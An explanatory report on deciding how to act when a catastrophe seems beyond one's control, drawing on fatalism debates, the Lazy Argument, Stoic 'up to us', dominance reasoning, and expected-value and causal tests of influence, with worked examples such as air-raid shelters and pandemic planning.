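# Deciding how to act when you seem to have no control over a catastrophe

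## What does it mean to lack control over a catastrophe?

A catastrophe is an event that reaches many people, harms them severely and goes on harming them for a long time. These measures (scope, magnitude and duration) come from *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks*, which classes the very worst cases, such as the permanent extinction of humanity, as existential. People worry about possible causes such as nuclear war, climate disaster, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of those who expect a catastrophe also think that nothing they do will affect it. What they should do is a question for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Psychologists have studied how this belief affects the people who hold it.

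Believing that the end of the world is near seems to be separate from believing that there is no point in trying. Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, surveyed 1,409 Americans, and nearly a third expected the world to end within their lifetime. (The team recruited across six religious and nonreligious groups, so the national share may be somewhat different.) They doubted that everyone who expects the end gives up, so their questionnaire measures how near people think the end is separately from how much influence they think they have over it. According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, respondents who thought the end was near also judged global threats more severe and gave more support to extreme measures against them, such as martial law or spending a massive share of the national budget. The survey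 cannot show that the belief causes the support, and people can support martial law without thinking that they can do anything themselves.

### Three judgements that sound alike

A person who says "there is nothing I can do" about a coming disaster may mean that it is certain to happen, that nobody can change whether it happens, or that she herself cannot change it. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support another.

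How likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can prevent it are separate questions. Suppose engineers warn a town council that its dam will fail in the next heavy rains, but the council votes to spend the repair money on something else. A resident who knows the councillors well may be certain that the dam will fail. She would be wrong to conclude that nobody can prevent it, since the councillors could still order the repairs. Now suppose geologists give a volcano a one in ten chance of erupting this decade, and no engineering could change that chance. An eruption is unlikely, but nobody has any control over whether it happens.

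Philosophers have long argued over whether the fact that something will happen means that nobody can stop it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, the classic case is Aristotle's sea battle. If someone said in 1900 that there would be a sea battle on 1 January 2100, and there is one, it can seem that her words were already true in 1900, that something about the world then made them true, and so that no one could ever have prevented the battle. An everyday example shows what is wrong with inferring inevitability from truth. If John shaved this morning, the statement that he did is true, but it doesn't follow that he lacked the power not to shave. If he hadn't shaved, the statement would have been false all along, so he would not have had to do the impossible and turn a truth into a falsehood. Even a correct and confident prediction of disaster therefore leaves open whether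 anyone can avert it.

The resident, by contrast, has no vote on the council, and the councillors do not return her calls. Perhaps she really cannot change whether the dam fails, though they can. Her lack of control does not imply that nobody has control, but if nobody can prevent the failure, then she can't either. "Nobody can prevent it" can mean that no single person could, or that no group could even if its members acted together. The difference matters a good deal for large catastrophes. No one household can halt the warming of the climate, but that is a poor reason for thinking that all the governments of the world could not slow it.

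Being certain that a catastrophe will happen is different from being powerless to prevent it. An airline passenger in a storm has no control over the landing, but it will very likely go well. The chair of the council has the casting vote on the dam repairs and has decided to vote against them. She knows that the dam will fail, even though she could prevent it.

The chair can be certain of the failure only because she is certain how she will vote. If she were undecided and gave herself even a one in ten chance of voting for repairs that would work, the chance of failure could be at most nine in ten. So a person who is seriously deliberating about an act that she believes would prevent a disaster cannot also treat the disaster as certain. If she thinks the disaster is 95% likely, she cannot tell from that figure alone whether her act could change the likelihood.

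The word "fatalism" can stand for several of these ideas. In ordinary speech it usually means resignation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers more often mean the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, describes another sense, in which human choice and action have no influence on future events, and finds it "barely coherent". This is a very odd claim to make about every future event, since people's choices plainly affect what they have for dinner, but it makes good sense as a claim about a single event, and it is true of the volcano. Here, "fatalism" will mean the view that a particular outcome will happen whatever anyone does, so trying to change it is pointless.

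### Full control, influence and perceived control

A person has full control over an outcome when it depends on her choice alone. She has influence, or partial control, when her choice changes the probability of the outcome without settling it. People use "control" for both. The online book Meaningness argues that complete control never occurs, even over a simple mechanical device, because a meteor, for instance, could always hit it. If so, "I have no control over the climate" is true in the same sense as "I have no control over my car", and nothing practical follows from it. To conclude that acting is useless, a person needs the much stronger claim that she has no influence.

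Psychologists can measure how much influence a person has over an outcome, at least in a laboratory. A volunteer chooses whether to press a button and watches whether a light comes on. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* describes the four counts needed: how often the outcome followed the action, how often it didn't, and the same two counts for the times when the volunteer did nothing. Suppose she presses 50 times, and the light comes on after 30 of the presses. She also holds back 50 times. If the light comes on in 30 of those cases too, she has no influence, because the chance is 60% either way. If it comes on in only 10 of them, pressing raises the chance from 20% to 60%. With full control, the light would come on every time she pressed and never when she didn't.

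Judging control requires comparing what happens if a person acts with what happens if she doesn't, and outside the laboratory people seldom get to see both. The experimenter knows the volunteer's true influence because she set it herself, but the same psychologists remark that this is almost never so in the real world. The comparison is particularly hard for catastrophes, since nobody can run a full-scale nuclear war 50 times with a protest movement and 50 times without. A person who asks whether she could affect a catastrophe must estimate its probability both if she acts and if she doesn't, and she will observe at most one outcome.

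Perceived control is how much control a person believes she has, which can be more or less than she actually has. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* also distinguishes a person's sense of control from how controllable her environment objectively is. The psychologist Ellen Skinner, whose account appears in *The relationship between perception of control and mood*, divides perceived control into beliefs about competence (am I effective?) and contingency (are my actions effective?). During an epidemic, one man may believe that masks work but doubt that he could keep one on through a working day, while his neighbour is sure he could wear one but believes that masks do nothing. Both would report that they can't protect themselves, but they would need different evidence to change their minds.

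The personal control that Billet and colleagues measured was also a perception, so we cannot tell from their data whether the respondents who felt powerless were right.

### Acts, states, outcomes and expected value

Decision theorists describe choices under uncertainty in terms of acts, states and outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces these terms with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. An act is something the walker can choose, such as taking the umbrella or leaving it. A state is a fact outside the walker's control that helps determine the result, such as whether it rains. An outcome is what the walker ends up with, such as being wet, or being dry with an umbrella to carry. The walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

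| | It rains (0.6) | It does not rain (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act:

EV(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × V(outcome)

Leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it gives 5 whatever the weather, so the theory recommends taking it. (The encyclopedia's own term is "expected utility", where utility is usually a measure of what the person prefers.)

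What she should do can depend on how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as on their order and probabilities. Suppose she minds getting wet less and rates the outcomes 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry but encumbered, and 2 for wet. The order and probabilities are the same as before, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

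A person can have no influence over an event and still have a lot of influence over how it affects people. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so both rows of the walker's table use the same 0.6. Her choice still matters because whether she gets wet depends on both the rain and the umbrella. Similarly, the resident below the dam cannot save it, but she can move her family to higher ground.

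If a person lists a catastrophe in her decision table as a state with a fixed probability, she has assumed that her act does not affect it. If she thinks that her act might affect it, she must let its probability differ between the rows for each act. Suppose villagers could lower the chance of losing their village to fire from 0.5 to 0.4 by clearing the dry brush around their houses before the fire season. If losing the village is 100 units worse than keeping it, clearing the brush has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, and it is worth doing if the effort is less than 10 units of burden. A villager who entered 0.5 in both rows would count the effort but no benefit, so she would conclude that clearing the brush is not worthwhile because of how she set up the table.

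### Four questions for someone who expects the worst

Ruby's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an online essay about AI risk, lists four things a person facing a likely catastrophe has to work out: what to believe about it, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel. Settling one does not settle the others. A woman who lives in an earthquake zone might believe, on good evidence, that a severe earthquake will probably strike within thirty years. She still has to decide whether to move away, strengthen her house or campaign for stricter building rules. Once she has decided, she might think about earthquakes every night, or once a year when she replaces her stored water. She might feel dread or be quite cheerful, and neither would show that she had the probability wrong.

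People confuse these questions. Someone who feels hopeless may mistake the feeling for an estimate of her influence, and someone who thinks the odds are terrible may assume that this settles what she should do. The rest of this report is mainly about what to do. It also discusses belief, because a person's beliefs supply the probabilities she uses to decide, and attention and feeling, because they affect whether she does what she has decided to do.

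### Where the writing comes from

The oldest writing on the subject is Greek and Roman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* recounts how Aristotle, Epicurus and the Stoics discussed which things are "up to us", partly in reply to arguments that the future is inevitable and that we are powerless to shape it. Their examples were mostly battles, illnesses and private misfortunes. The atomic bomb extended the question to a disaster that human beings would cause but most of them had no say in. In "On Living in an Atomic Age", the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis hoped that if the bomb came, people would be doing "sensible and human things" when it did. In the terms above, this is advice about attention and conduct, not about changing the probability of war.

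Psychologists began studying this subject by looking at public fear of particular hazards. Researchers call hazards that people see as uncontrollable and lethal "dread risks." *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* gives the example of nuclear power, which laypeople rate as far riskier than experts do. Research on climate change added the question of whether people think that they, or anyone, can change what happens. One line of this research, described in *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs*, contrasts people who see the world and its institutions as fixed with people who believe that human effort can change them.

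The most recent writing is about AI, and much of it appeared on the web forum LessWrong. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, posted an essay there advising readers to aim for "dying with dignity". Ruby, Jeffrey Ladish, Duncan Sabien, Gretta Duleba and others posted replies and alternatives. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected and summarised these posts in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, and enlarged the collection a year later. (The alignment problem is the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values.) They observe that the posts on facing despair deal mostly with emotional stances and philosophies rather than actions. Detailed accounts of how to choose come instead from decision theorists and moral philosophers, most of whom were not writing about the end of the world.

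## If you cannot prevent a catastrophe, does nothing you do matter?

A person who thinks she cannot stop a catastrophe may also conclude that nothing she does matters. Some people conclude this without any evidence about the catastrophe, reasoning that effort will fail if the disaster is going to happen and is unnecessary if it isn't. This argument is more than two thousand years old, and the first good reply to it is nearly as old.

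### The Lazy Argument

The best-known statement of the argument is in Cicero's *De Fato* ("On Fate"), a dialogue that takes place soon after the death of Julius Caesar. The example is a sick man who could call a doctor:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
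3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called this the idle or Lazy Argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. It would apply just as well to repairing a dam or eating lunch as to calling a doctor. According to Bailly's *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of course notes on Stoicism, people used it against the Stoics, who believed that everything is determined. Presumably they wanted the Stoics to admit that their view of fate had an absurd consequence, and did not want anyone to stop calling doctors.

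The argument can be made without a belief in fate. Cicero points out that one can replace "it is fated that you will recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover" and leave the rest unchanged.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied by dividing facts into simple and complex ones. His example of a simple fact is that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. This is an odd example, since a person can usually act in ways that make him die sooner. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we can't add that this will happen whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman. Nor can we say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. These events are co-fated, meaning that the outcome is fated together with the act that leads to it. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. If so, it is false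 that he would recover without calling one, and the first premise fails.

The wrestling example makes this reply look stronger than it is. Wrestling requires an opponent by definition, but many patients recover without a doctor and many die despite seeing one. Whether a doctor helps is a matter of cause and effect, which someone has to check for the particular doctor and illness. So Chrysippus shows that effort can matter even when an event is fated, but he doesn't show that any particular effort is worth making. A flood that a town could hold back with sandbags is like Milo's match. A volcanic eruption is more like the day of Socrates's death, and nothing in the reply suggests that anyone could stop it.

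Carneades, a later philosopher of Plato's Academy, had a different objection. He argued that if everything happens through earlier causes, then necessity produces everything and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. He would object that if the patient was always fated to call the doctor, it is hard to see how the decision was his. Chrysippus thought he could explain this. A person who pushes a roller starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. Similarly, outside events prompt our decisions, but our own nature determines how we respond. Cicero thought this compromise ended up supporting necessity.

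Chrysippus therefore answers the Lazy Argument but leaves a problem about free will, which philosophers still debate. The patient has reason to call the doctor before that problem is solved, because the doctor can still cure him even if earlier causes made him call.

### Precautions in an air raid

Dummett (1964) reports in *Bringing About the Past* that the argument was very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. In his example, a man sets off for the shelter when the siren sounds, and a fatalist tells him that he will either die in the raid or not. If he will, his precautions will be ineffective, and if he won't, they are superfluous. Either way, he may as well stay in bed. People even applied this reasoning to single bombs. If a bomb had your number on it, precautions would not save you from it, and if it didn't, you didn't need them.

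Some philosophers reject the argument's first step, denying that statements about the future are already true or false. Dummett doubts that this helps, because the fatalist can say instead that "You will be killed in this raid" is going to become true or going to become false. Dummett also accepts that if the man is going to die, any precautions he takes will be ineffective.

Dummett thinks the fatalist goes wrong in claiming that precautions are superfluous if the man is going to survive. From "You will not die", the fatalist infers "If you take no precautions, you will not die". Dummett accepts this, but only in a weak sense of "if", in which the sentence is true simply because the man does not die. In this sense, "If you take no precautions, you will die" can also be true, as long as the man does take precautions. So it is consistent to say that he will not die and that the shelter saves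 him. Suppose he goes to the shelter and a bomb flattens his bedroom. He has survived the raid, but it doesn't follow that he would have survived it in bed.

To call the shelter superfluous, the fatalist needs to know what would have happened if the man had stayed at home. Dummett avoids building his reply on this stronger sense of "if" because it is notoriously hard to define, but the fatalist needs it. There is a similar gap in the part of the argument that Dummett accepts. If the man stays in bed and dies, he took no precautions that could have failed, and he might have lived if he had gone to the shelter.

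The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Charlow (2022) quotes in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, argued that the fatalist goes wrong in combining the two cases. If I suppose that I will die in the raid, I may reasonably infer that precautions are pointless, but this does not follow logically from my death. I can conclude that precautions are pointless "either way" only if that follows from each possibility, and it follows from neither. Charlow adds that reasonable precautions always have a point, which is to reduce risk. Even a man who survives the raid unharmed should usually think there is some chance that the shelter saved him.

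None of this proves that shelters work, because Dummett's reply to the fatalist can also be used to defend a useless action. In a paper mainly about whether it makes sense to try to affect the past, he imagines a tribe whose young men go on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to return, and the chief dances for all six days to make them brave. On the fifth day, someone objects that the young men have already been either brave or cowardly, so more dancing is either superfluous or fruitless. The chief can answer as Dummett answers the fatalist, but he is surely still wasting his energy, because dancing has no effect on distant hunters, let alone on a hunt that is already over. The case for going to a shelter also depends on causal facts, such as whether its walls can withstand a blast.

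### Dominance reasoning

In decision theory, one act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every state of the world considered. Dominance reasoning means choosing an act because it dominates the alternatives. It is attractive because it seems to let you choose without working out how likely each state is.

The fatalist's argument is an example. Suppose going to the shelter causes 1 unit of discomfort and death is as bad as 1,000 units. The chance of dying is 1% in the shelter and 5% outside it.

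| | You die | You survive | Chance of dying | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −1,001 | −1 | 1% | −11 |
| Stay out | −1,000 | 0 | 5% | −50 |

Staying out is better by 1 unit in each of the first two columns. If you are going to die, you may as well die in a warm bed, and if you are going to live, you may as well live without having spent the night in a shelter. Dominance reasoning therefore favours staying out. The expected values favour the shelter by a wide margin:

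EV(shelter) = 0.01 × (−1,001) + 0.99 × (−1) = −11

EV(stay out) = 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 0 = −50

Comparing the acts one column at a time leaves out the shelter's main benefit, which is that it makes you less likely to end up in the column where you die. Cutting the chance of death by 4 percentage points adds 40 units, and the discomfort subtracts only 1. Dominance reasoning is sound only if the act does not affect which state holds. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* warns that the dominance principle looks sensible but sometimes leads to very bad choices.

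The fatalist could have reached the right answer by luck. If the shelter lowered the chance of death only from 5% to 4.95%, going there would be worth −50.5, and the man should stay in bed. But dominance reasoning would favour staying in bed however good the shelter was, so we can't use it to decide whether this shelter is worth the trouble.

Another remedy is to choose different states. *Intervention*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, gives the example of a student who is deciding whether to study and lists "the test is difficult" as a state. This must refer to the questions the instructor set. If it means how hard the student finds them, studying can change it, and it doesn't belong among the states. "You die" is a bad choice of state for the same reason. Where the bombs fall, and how powerful they are, does not depend on where the man spends the night. Suppose no blast that would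 kill him at home would spare him there while killing him in the shelter, and that the shelter never puts him in danger he would have escaped in bed. Then the same figures give this table:

| | No deadly blast (95%) | Deadly at home only (4%) | Deadly in both places (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −1 | −1 | −1,001 | −11 |
| Stay out | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −50 |

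The expected values have not changed, but staying out no longer dominates, because it is better by 1 unit in two columns and worse by 999 in the third.

Charlow describes the same mistake in a decision about smoking. He enjoyed smoking, so he would rather smoke if he was going to get cancer, and also if he wasn't. Dominance reasoning would imply that he should smoke, but he quit because smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer.

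### Nuclear disarmament

Dominance reasoning can mislead people who want to act as well as those who have given up. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed an argument for nuclear disarmament in *The Logic of Decision*, whose first chapter has a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". A country can arm or disarm, and there will be either war or peace. Someone might argue that the country should disarm because it is better to have disarmed in either case, and that it seems not to matter how much better.

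Jeffrey's objection is that nuclear weapons might deter an attack. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes him as saying that the argument also needs the premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". Believers in deterrence deny this premise. They can agree that disarmament is better whether or not there is a war and still think it makes war too likely.

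Whether a country should disarm can depend on how much disarming would raise the chance of war. Suppose war is worth −100 to an armed country and −60 to a disarmed one, while peace is worth 0 to an armed country and 20 to a disarmed one. If an armed country has a 10% chance of war, the expected value of arming is −10. If disarming would raise that chance to 50%, its expected value is 0.5 × (−60) + 0.5 × 20 = −20, so arming is better. The two policies are equally good if disarming would raise the chance to 37.5%, and disarming is better if the chance would be lower than that.

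So Jeffrey's objection does not show that disarmament is a mistake. As he observed, its supporters could grant that weapons deter deliberate attacks but argue that weapons also make accidental war more likely by about as much. The chance of war would then be the same under both policies, and the dominance argument would be sound. But to show this, they would need evidence about attacks and accidents, which the original argument appeared not to require.

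Jeffrey's own theory handles these cases by weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey wanted to deal with states that are not independent of acts without relying on ideas about causes. This creates a difficulty because an act can be a sign of an outcome without affecting it. Households with sandbags probably flood more often than households without them, since people who live beside rivers buy sandbags, but throwing the sandbags away would not reduce a household's risk of flooding.

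In this example, we can compare houses that are equally close to the river. Newcomb's problem is harder. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would also take a second box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, yet people who take one box usually leave much richer. *Intervention* suggests that a person's character causes both the prediction and the choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether dominance reasoning is sound here. For shelters and sandbags, though, the relevant probability is the one the act would bring about, and correlation alone is not enough.

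### When the probability really is the same

Sometimes nothing a person can do will change the probability of a catastrophe, but she can't establish this by pointing out that the catastrophe will either happen or not. By Dummett's reasoning, if she can predict from causal laws that nothing will save the village below the volcano, she can't consistently believe that she has the power to save it. However, her prediction has to account for anything she might do, and testing whether her actions would change the probability is a separate and often difficult task.

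Suppose she has done this and the probability is the same under every act. Then dominance reasoning is sound, and no act is justified by its effect on whether the catastrophe happens. For the man in the air raid, if the shelter leaves his chance of death at 5%, going there is worth −51 and staying in bed is worth −50, so he should stay in bed.

But some of his acts can still be better than others. If his company would be worth 3 units to a frightened neighbour in the shelter, and he counts her comfort along with his own, he should go after all. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change this. If death counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, both acts look terrible, but the extra loss is the same for each and cancels out when we compare them, so going is still better by 2 units. People who dwell on a huge disaster may feel that small benefits are worthless, but those benefits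 are as large as before.

More generally, let p be the fixed probability of the catastrophe. The difference in expected value between two acts, A and B, is

p × (how much better A is than B if it happens) + (1 − p) × (how much better A is than B if it doesn't)

The first term is larger for acts such as moving your family to high ground before the dam fails, and the second is larger for acts that matter mostly because the disaster may not happen.

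The value of p also affects which act is best. Suppose a woman on a volcanic island can afford either to stock an emergency store with food and bandages or to mend the school roof. If the volcano erupts, the store is worth 40 units and the roof nothing, because the school will be under ash. If it doesn't erupt, the store is worth 2 and the roof 20. With a 10% chance of an eruption, the store has an expected value of 5.8 and the roof 18, so she should mend the roof. With a 90% chance, the store is worth 36.2 and the roof 2, so she should stock the store. Her money can't prevent an eruption. If she spent it on trying to, because she thought she would lose nothing by assuming she had control, she would lose the store or the roof.

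## How can you test whether you can affect an outcome?

You may waste effort if you overestimate your influence over a catastrophe, or miss a chance to help prevent it if you underestimate that influence. Philosophers, lawyers and decision analysts have developed several tests that bear on whether you can affect an outcome. The tests sometimes give different results for the same act, largely because they were designed for different purposes.

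A civil servant who works on rural bus services has an offer from the health ministry to spend a year on a small team that prepares for pandemics. She would help finish a plan for getting masks, drugs and extra staff to hospitals. She worries that an outbreak might overwhelm the country's hospitals in the next 20 years, and she wants to know whether a year of her work could affect that outcome.

### Is it up to her alone?

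In *The Handbook*, Epictetus, who taught Stoic philosophy in the first and second centuries AD, divides everything into what is in our power and what is not. He puts opinion, impulse, desire and aversion in the first group, and the body, property, reputation and public office in the second, since other people or bad luck can take those from us. He told his students to check every distressing impression against this division and, if it was about something outside their power, to be ready to answer that "it does not concern you".

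Epictetus's longer *Discourses* open with a chapter called *Of the things which are in our power*, which cuts the first list down to one item. That item is the right use of appearances, or roughly how we judge and respond to what we perceive. He describes travellers who sit in port while the north wind blows, tormenting themselves about when the west wind will come. He answers that it will come when it chooses, or when the wind god Aeolus does, because God did not make them managers of the winds.

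By this test, it is clearly not up to the civil servant whether an outbreak overwhelms the hospitals. Even finishing the plan is not up to her, because the minister could disband the team or she could fall ill. Only her judgements and her decision to try are up to her. The same is true of her present job, where a shortage of drivers could ruin the best bus timetable. Both outcomes go on the second list, so the test can't help her choose between the jobs. Epictetus was instead trying to stop people from staking their happiness on things they could lose.

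Modern Stoicism's *Misunderstanding Stoicism* quotes a passage in which Epictetus advises handling external things with care because how we use them matters, so a Stoic should not ignore a pandemic or an oncoming bus. Still, Epictetus pays little attention to whether a particular effort would work. He admires Agrippinus, who heard that the Senate was trying him, said he hoped it would turn out well, and went off to exercise. When Agrippinus learned that the Senate had banished him but left him his property, he went to dinner. His calm is impressive, but Epictetus does not consider whether Agrippinus could have got a better verdict by going to the Senate to argue.

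### Does "up to us" mean "in our control"?

Many people know this division as the "dichotomy of control". Modern Stoicism suspects that the philosopher William Irvine popularized the phrase with his 2009 book *A Guide to the Good Life*. Whether "control" is the right word depends on how you translate the Greek *eph' hēmin*. Dickinson College Commentaries' *What Is and Is Not in Our Control* translates it as "in our control". Living Stoicism's *What is Controlling What?* (2023) calls the control reading a "naïve misinterpretation" and prefers the scholar A. A. Long's translation, "up to us". Aristotle used the same words centuries earlier, and according to *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics 1113b7-8 and free choice*, the best translation depends on the context.

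Tremblay, in *What Many People Misunderstand about the Stoic Dichotomy of Control*, argues that the dichotomy is about what depends on us or has its cause in us. Defining "control" as the ability to decide something on the spot would leave out the anger of a man with a violent temper. He can't simply decide to be calm, but the Stoics would say that his anger is up to him because it comes from his own beliefs and character, which he is responsible for changing. Defining "control" as strong influence would include how well a footballer plays, even though a sprained ankle could stop him from playing at all. Tremblay suggests judging whether something is up to you by asking whether anything external to you can stop it.

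The translation matters for the man with the temper, who may wrongly think he has failed as a Stoic because he can't control his temper. It doesn't change how we classify the pandemic, since many external things could stop the civil servant from preventing it. In ordinary speech, a harvest can depend on the farmer and also on the rain, so "it depends on us" might seem to include the pandemic. Tremblay's test excludes this weaker kind of dependence, which is the kind the civil servant is asking about.

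In a comment on Tremblay's article, the physician Ronald Pies questioned whether everything is either up to us or not. He thinks it is a matter of degree. For example, how much pain a patient feels after surgery depends partly on how he responds to it and partly on his injuries and painkillers. Tremblay replied that the physical sensation is not up to the patient, but his judgement that it is bad is. *Intervention*, the textbook chapter on decision theory, also suggests that control may come in degrees, and that we have less of it over our physiology than over what we do at a particular moment.

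### A class of things partly in our control

Irvine added a third class to Epictetus's two. In an interview with The Art of Manliness, he says that we have complete control over some things, such as our character, none over others, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and only some control over the rest. For example, if you are nice to people, they will probably be nice to you, but you can't be sure of it. He would think a lot about what we fully control, not at all about what we have no control over, and a moderate amount about what we partly control.

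Pandemic preparedness seems to belong among the things we can partly control, unlike the sunrise. Irvine also recommends measures that, like a walker's umbrella, reduce the harm from an event we can't prevent. A civil servant planning for a pandemic can't stop a virus from emerging on another continent, but the plan might affect how many patients get a hospital bed.

Robertson, in *A response to James Warren's review in Polis, 26, 1, 2009*, objects that the third class, things partly under our control, is unnecessary. He argues that such things just have some parts we control and some we don't, so it would be better to list which are which. He also thinks the third class would damage Stoic ethics. For the Stoics, only what is up to us can be good, so things partly up to us would presumably be partly good, and our happiness would depend partly on fate. Irvine's own advice for such things is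 to aim at one's effort and not at the result, which Robertson regards as a restatement of the old division between what is up to us and what is not.

Robertson's list would help the civil servant separate what she controls, such as how carefully she drafts the plan, from what she doesn't, such as whether the minister funds it. But she can't divide up the chance of a catastrophe in the same way, because it depends on her drafting, the minister's decision and the virus together, just as the area of a field depends on its length and width. She can't tell how much her drafting matters without considering the other two, since even the best plan is useless if nobody funds it.

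The middle category is also too broad to settle what she should do. It would include both an act that halved the chance of catastrophe and one that cut it by a millionth. It also seems wrong to decide how much thought to give an outcome purely by how much control she has over it. She may have far more control over the bus timetable than over the hospitals, but overwhelmed hospitals would be much worse than late buses.

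### Does her act change the probability?

The difference test compares the probability of the catastrophe under each act available to her. She has influence if

P(catastrophe | do A) ≠ P(catastrophe | do B)

The word "do" means that she brings the act about herself, which excludes cases like the sandbags, where an act is a sign of an outcome but doesn't affect it. *Intervention* describes such an act as setting a variable's value. A student can't directly set whether she wins a prize, but if studying leads to passing and passing leads to the prize, she can set whether she studies and the rest will follow. Likewise, the civil servant needs a chain of causes that starts with something she can do, rather than direct power over a virus.

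Suppose she makes these estimates:

- There is a 20% chance that a dangerous outbreak will reach the country in the next 20 years.
- If it does, it has a 50% chance of overwhelming the hospitals without a working plan and a 25% chance with one.
- The chance that a working plan will be ready in time is 50% if she stays with the buses and 52% if she joins the team.

Then the chance of catastrophe under each act is

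P(catastrophe | do: stay) = 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5%

P(catastrophe | do: join) = 0.2 × (0.52 × 0.25 + 0.48 × 0.5) = 7.4%

Joining the team passes the test because it lowers the chance of overwhelmed hospitals by a tenth of a percentage point. Whether that justifies a year of her time depends on what is at stake. If overwhelmed hospitals are as bad as losing 10,000 units of value, the reduction is worth 10 units. If her year on the buses would be worth 4 units, she should join.

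The test can be hard to apply because you need to know what your act would cause, and records of what usually happens can mislead you. In an example from *Intervention*, a potassium deficiency gives you spots in your vision and makes you crave bananas. The spots lead to a headache unless you eat a banana. If you always give in to the craving, you never get a headache, because the banana prevents it on days with a deficiency and there is nothing to prevent on other days. Someone reading your diary would find no headaches on days with or without a banana, and might conclude that bananas do nothing. But if you skipped the banana on a day with a deficiency, you would get a headache.

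Preparing for pandemics can look useless even if it saves many lives. If the governments facing the greatest danger prepare the most, countries with elaborate plans may do no better than countries without them.

### Does she contribute to the result?

Lawyers have long had to deal with people who cause harm that would have happened without them. Suppose two people separately set fires that merge and burn down a house. Both clearly helped destroy it, even though either fire alone would have been enough.

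In *Causation in Tort Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright (1985) developed an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré into the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") condition. An act contributes to a result if some set of conditions that actually held was enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without the act. If two fires burn down a house and either would have been enough alone, each fire meets this condition. The first fire, the dry timber and the oxygen are together enough to burn the house down without the second fire, but the timber and oxygen alone are not.

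The civil servant can pass this test while failing the difference test. Suppose the ministry will fund the plan if at least three of its five divisions prepare their parts. Four divisions are certain to, she spends the year preparing the fifth part, and the ministry funds the plan. Her part and any two others were enough to secure the money, and those two alone would not have been, so she contributed. But if she had stayed with the buses, the ministry would still have funded the plan.

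If the plan later holds back an outbreak, she can truthfully say that she helped to prevent a catastrophe. Having contributed may affect how people share credit, just as it affects who pays for the house. But if she only wants to make the catastrophe less likely, her contribution gives her no reason to join, and she should take the 4 units from the buses.

But a contribution that seems redundant can still be useful as insurance. If each of the other four divisions independently has a 10% chance of failing to prepare its part, there is a 94.8% chance that at least three succeed, which is enough to secure funding without her. If her division's part is certain, only two of the others need to succeed, and the chance of funding rises to 99.6%, so she now passes the difference test too. Before dismissing her contribution as redundant, she should check how sure she is that the others will do their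 jobs.

The NESS condition is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because it applies to conditions that actually held. She does not know yet which divisions will finish or whether an outbreak will come, so she can only estimate the probability that she will turn out to have contributed.

### What would control be worth?

Decision analysts, who apply decision theory to practical choices, sometimes imagine a wizard who offers to set an uncertain variable to whatever value you like. The value of control is the most you should pay for this service. James Matheson (1990) discussed how to calculate it in *Using Influence Diagrams to Value Information and Control*. If X is the variable and all the values are in the same units, the formula is

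Value of control of X = (best EV when you choose both your act and the value of X) − (best EV when you choose only your act)

Take the variable "a working plan is ready in time". Without the wizard, the civil servant's best choice is to join the team, which has an expected value of 0.074 × (−10,000) = −740. Staying with the buses is worth 4 − 750 = −746. If the wizard guaranteed a plan, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, and she could go back to the buses. This is worth 4 − 500 = −496. So the value of controlling the plan is

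−496 − (−740) = 244 units

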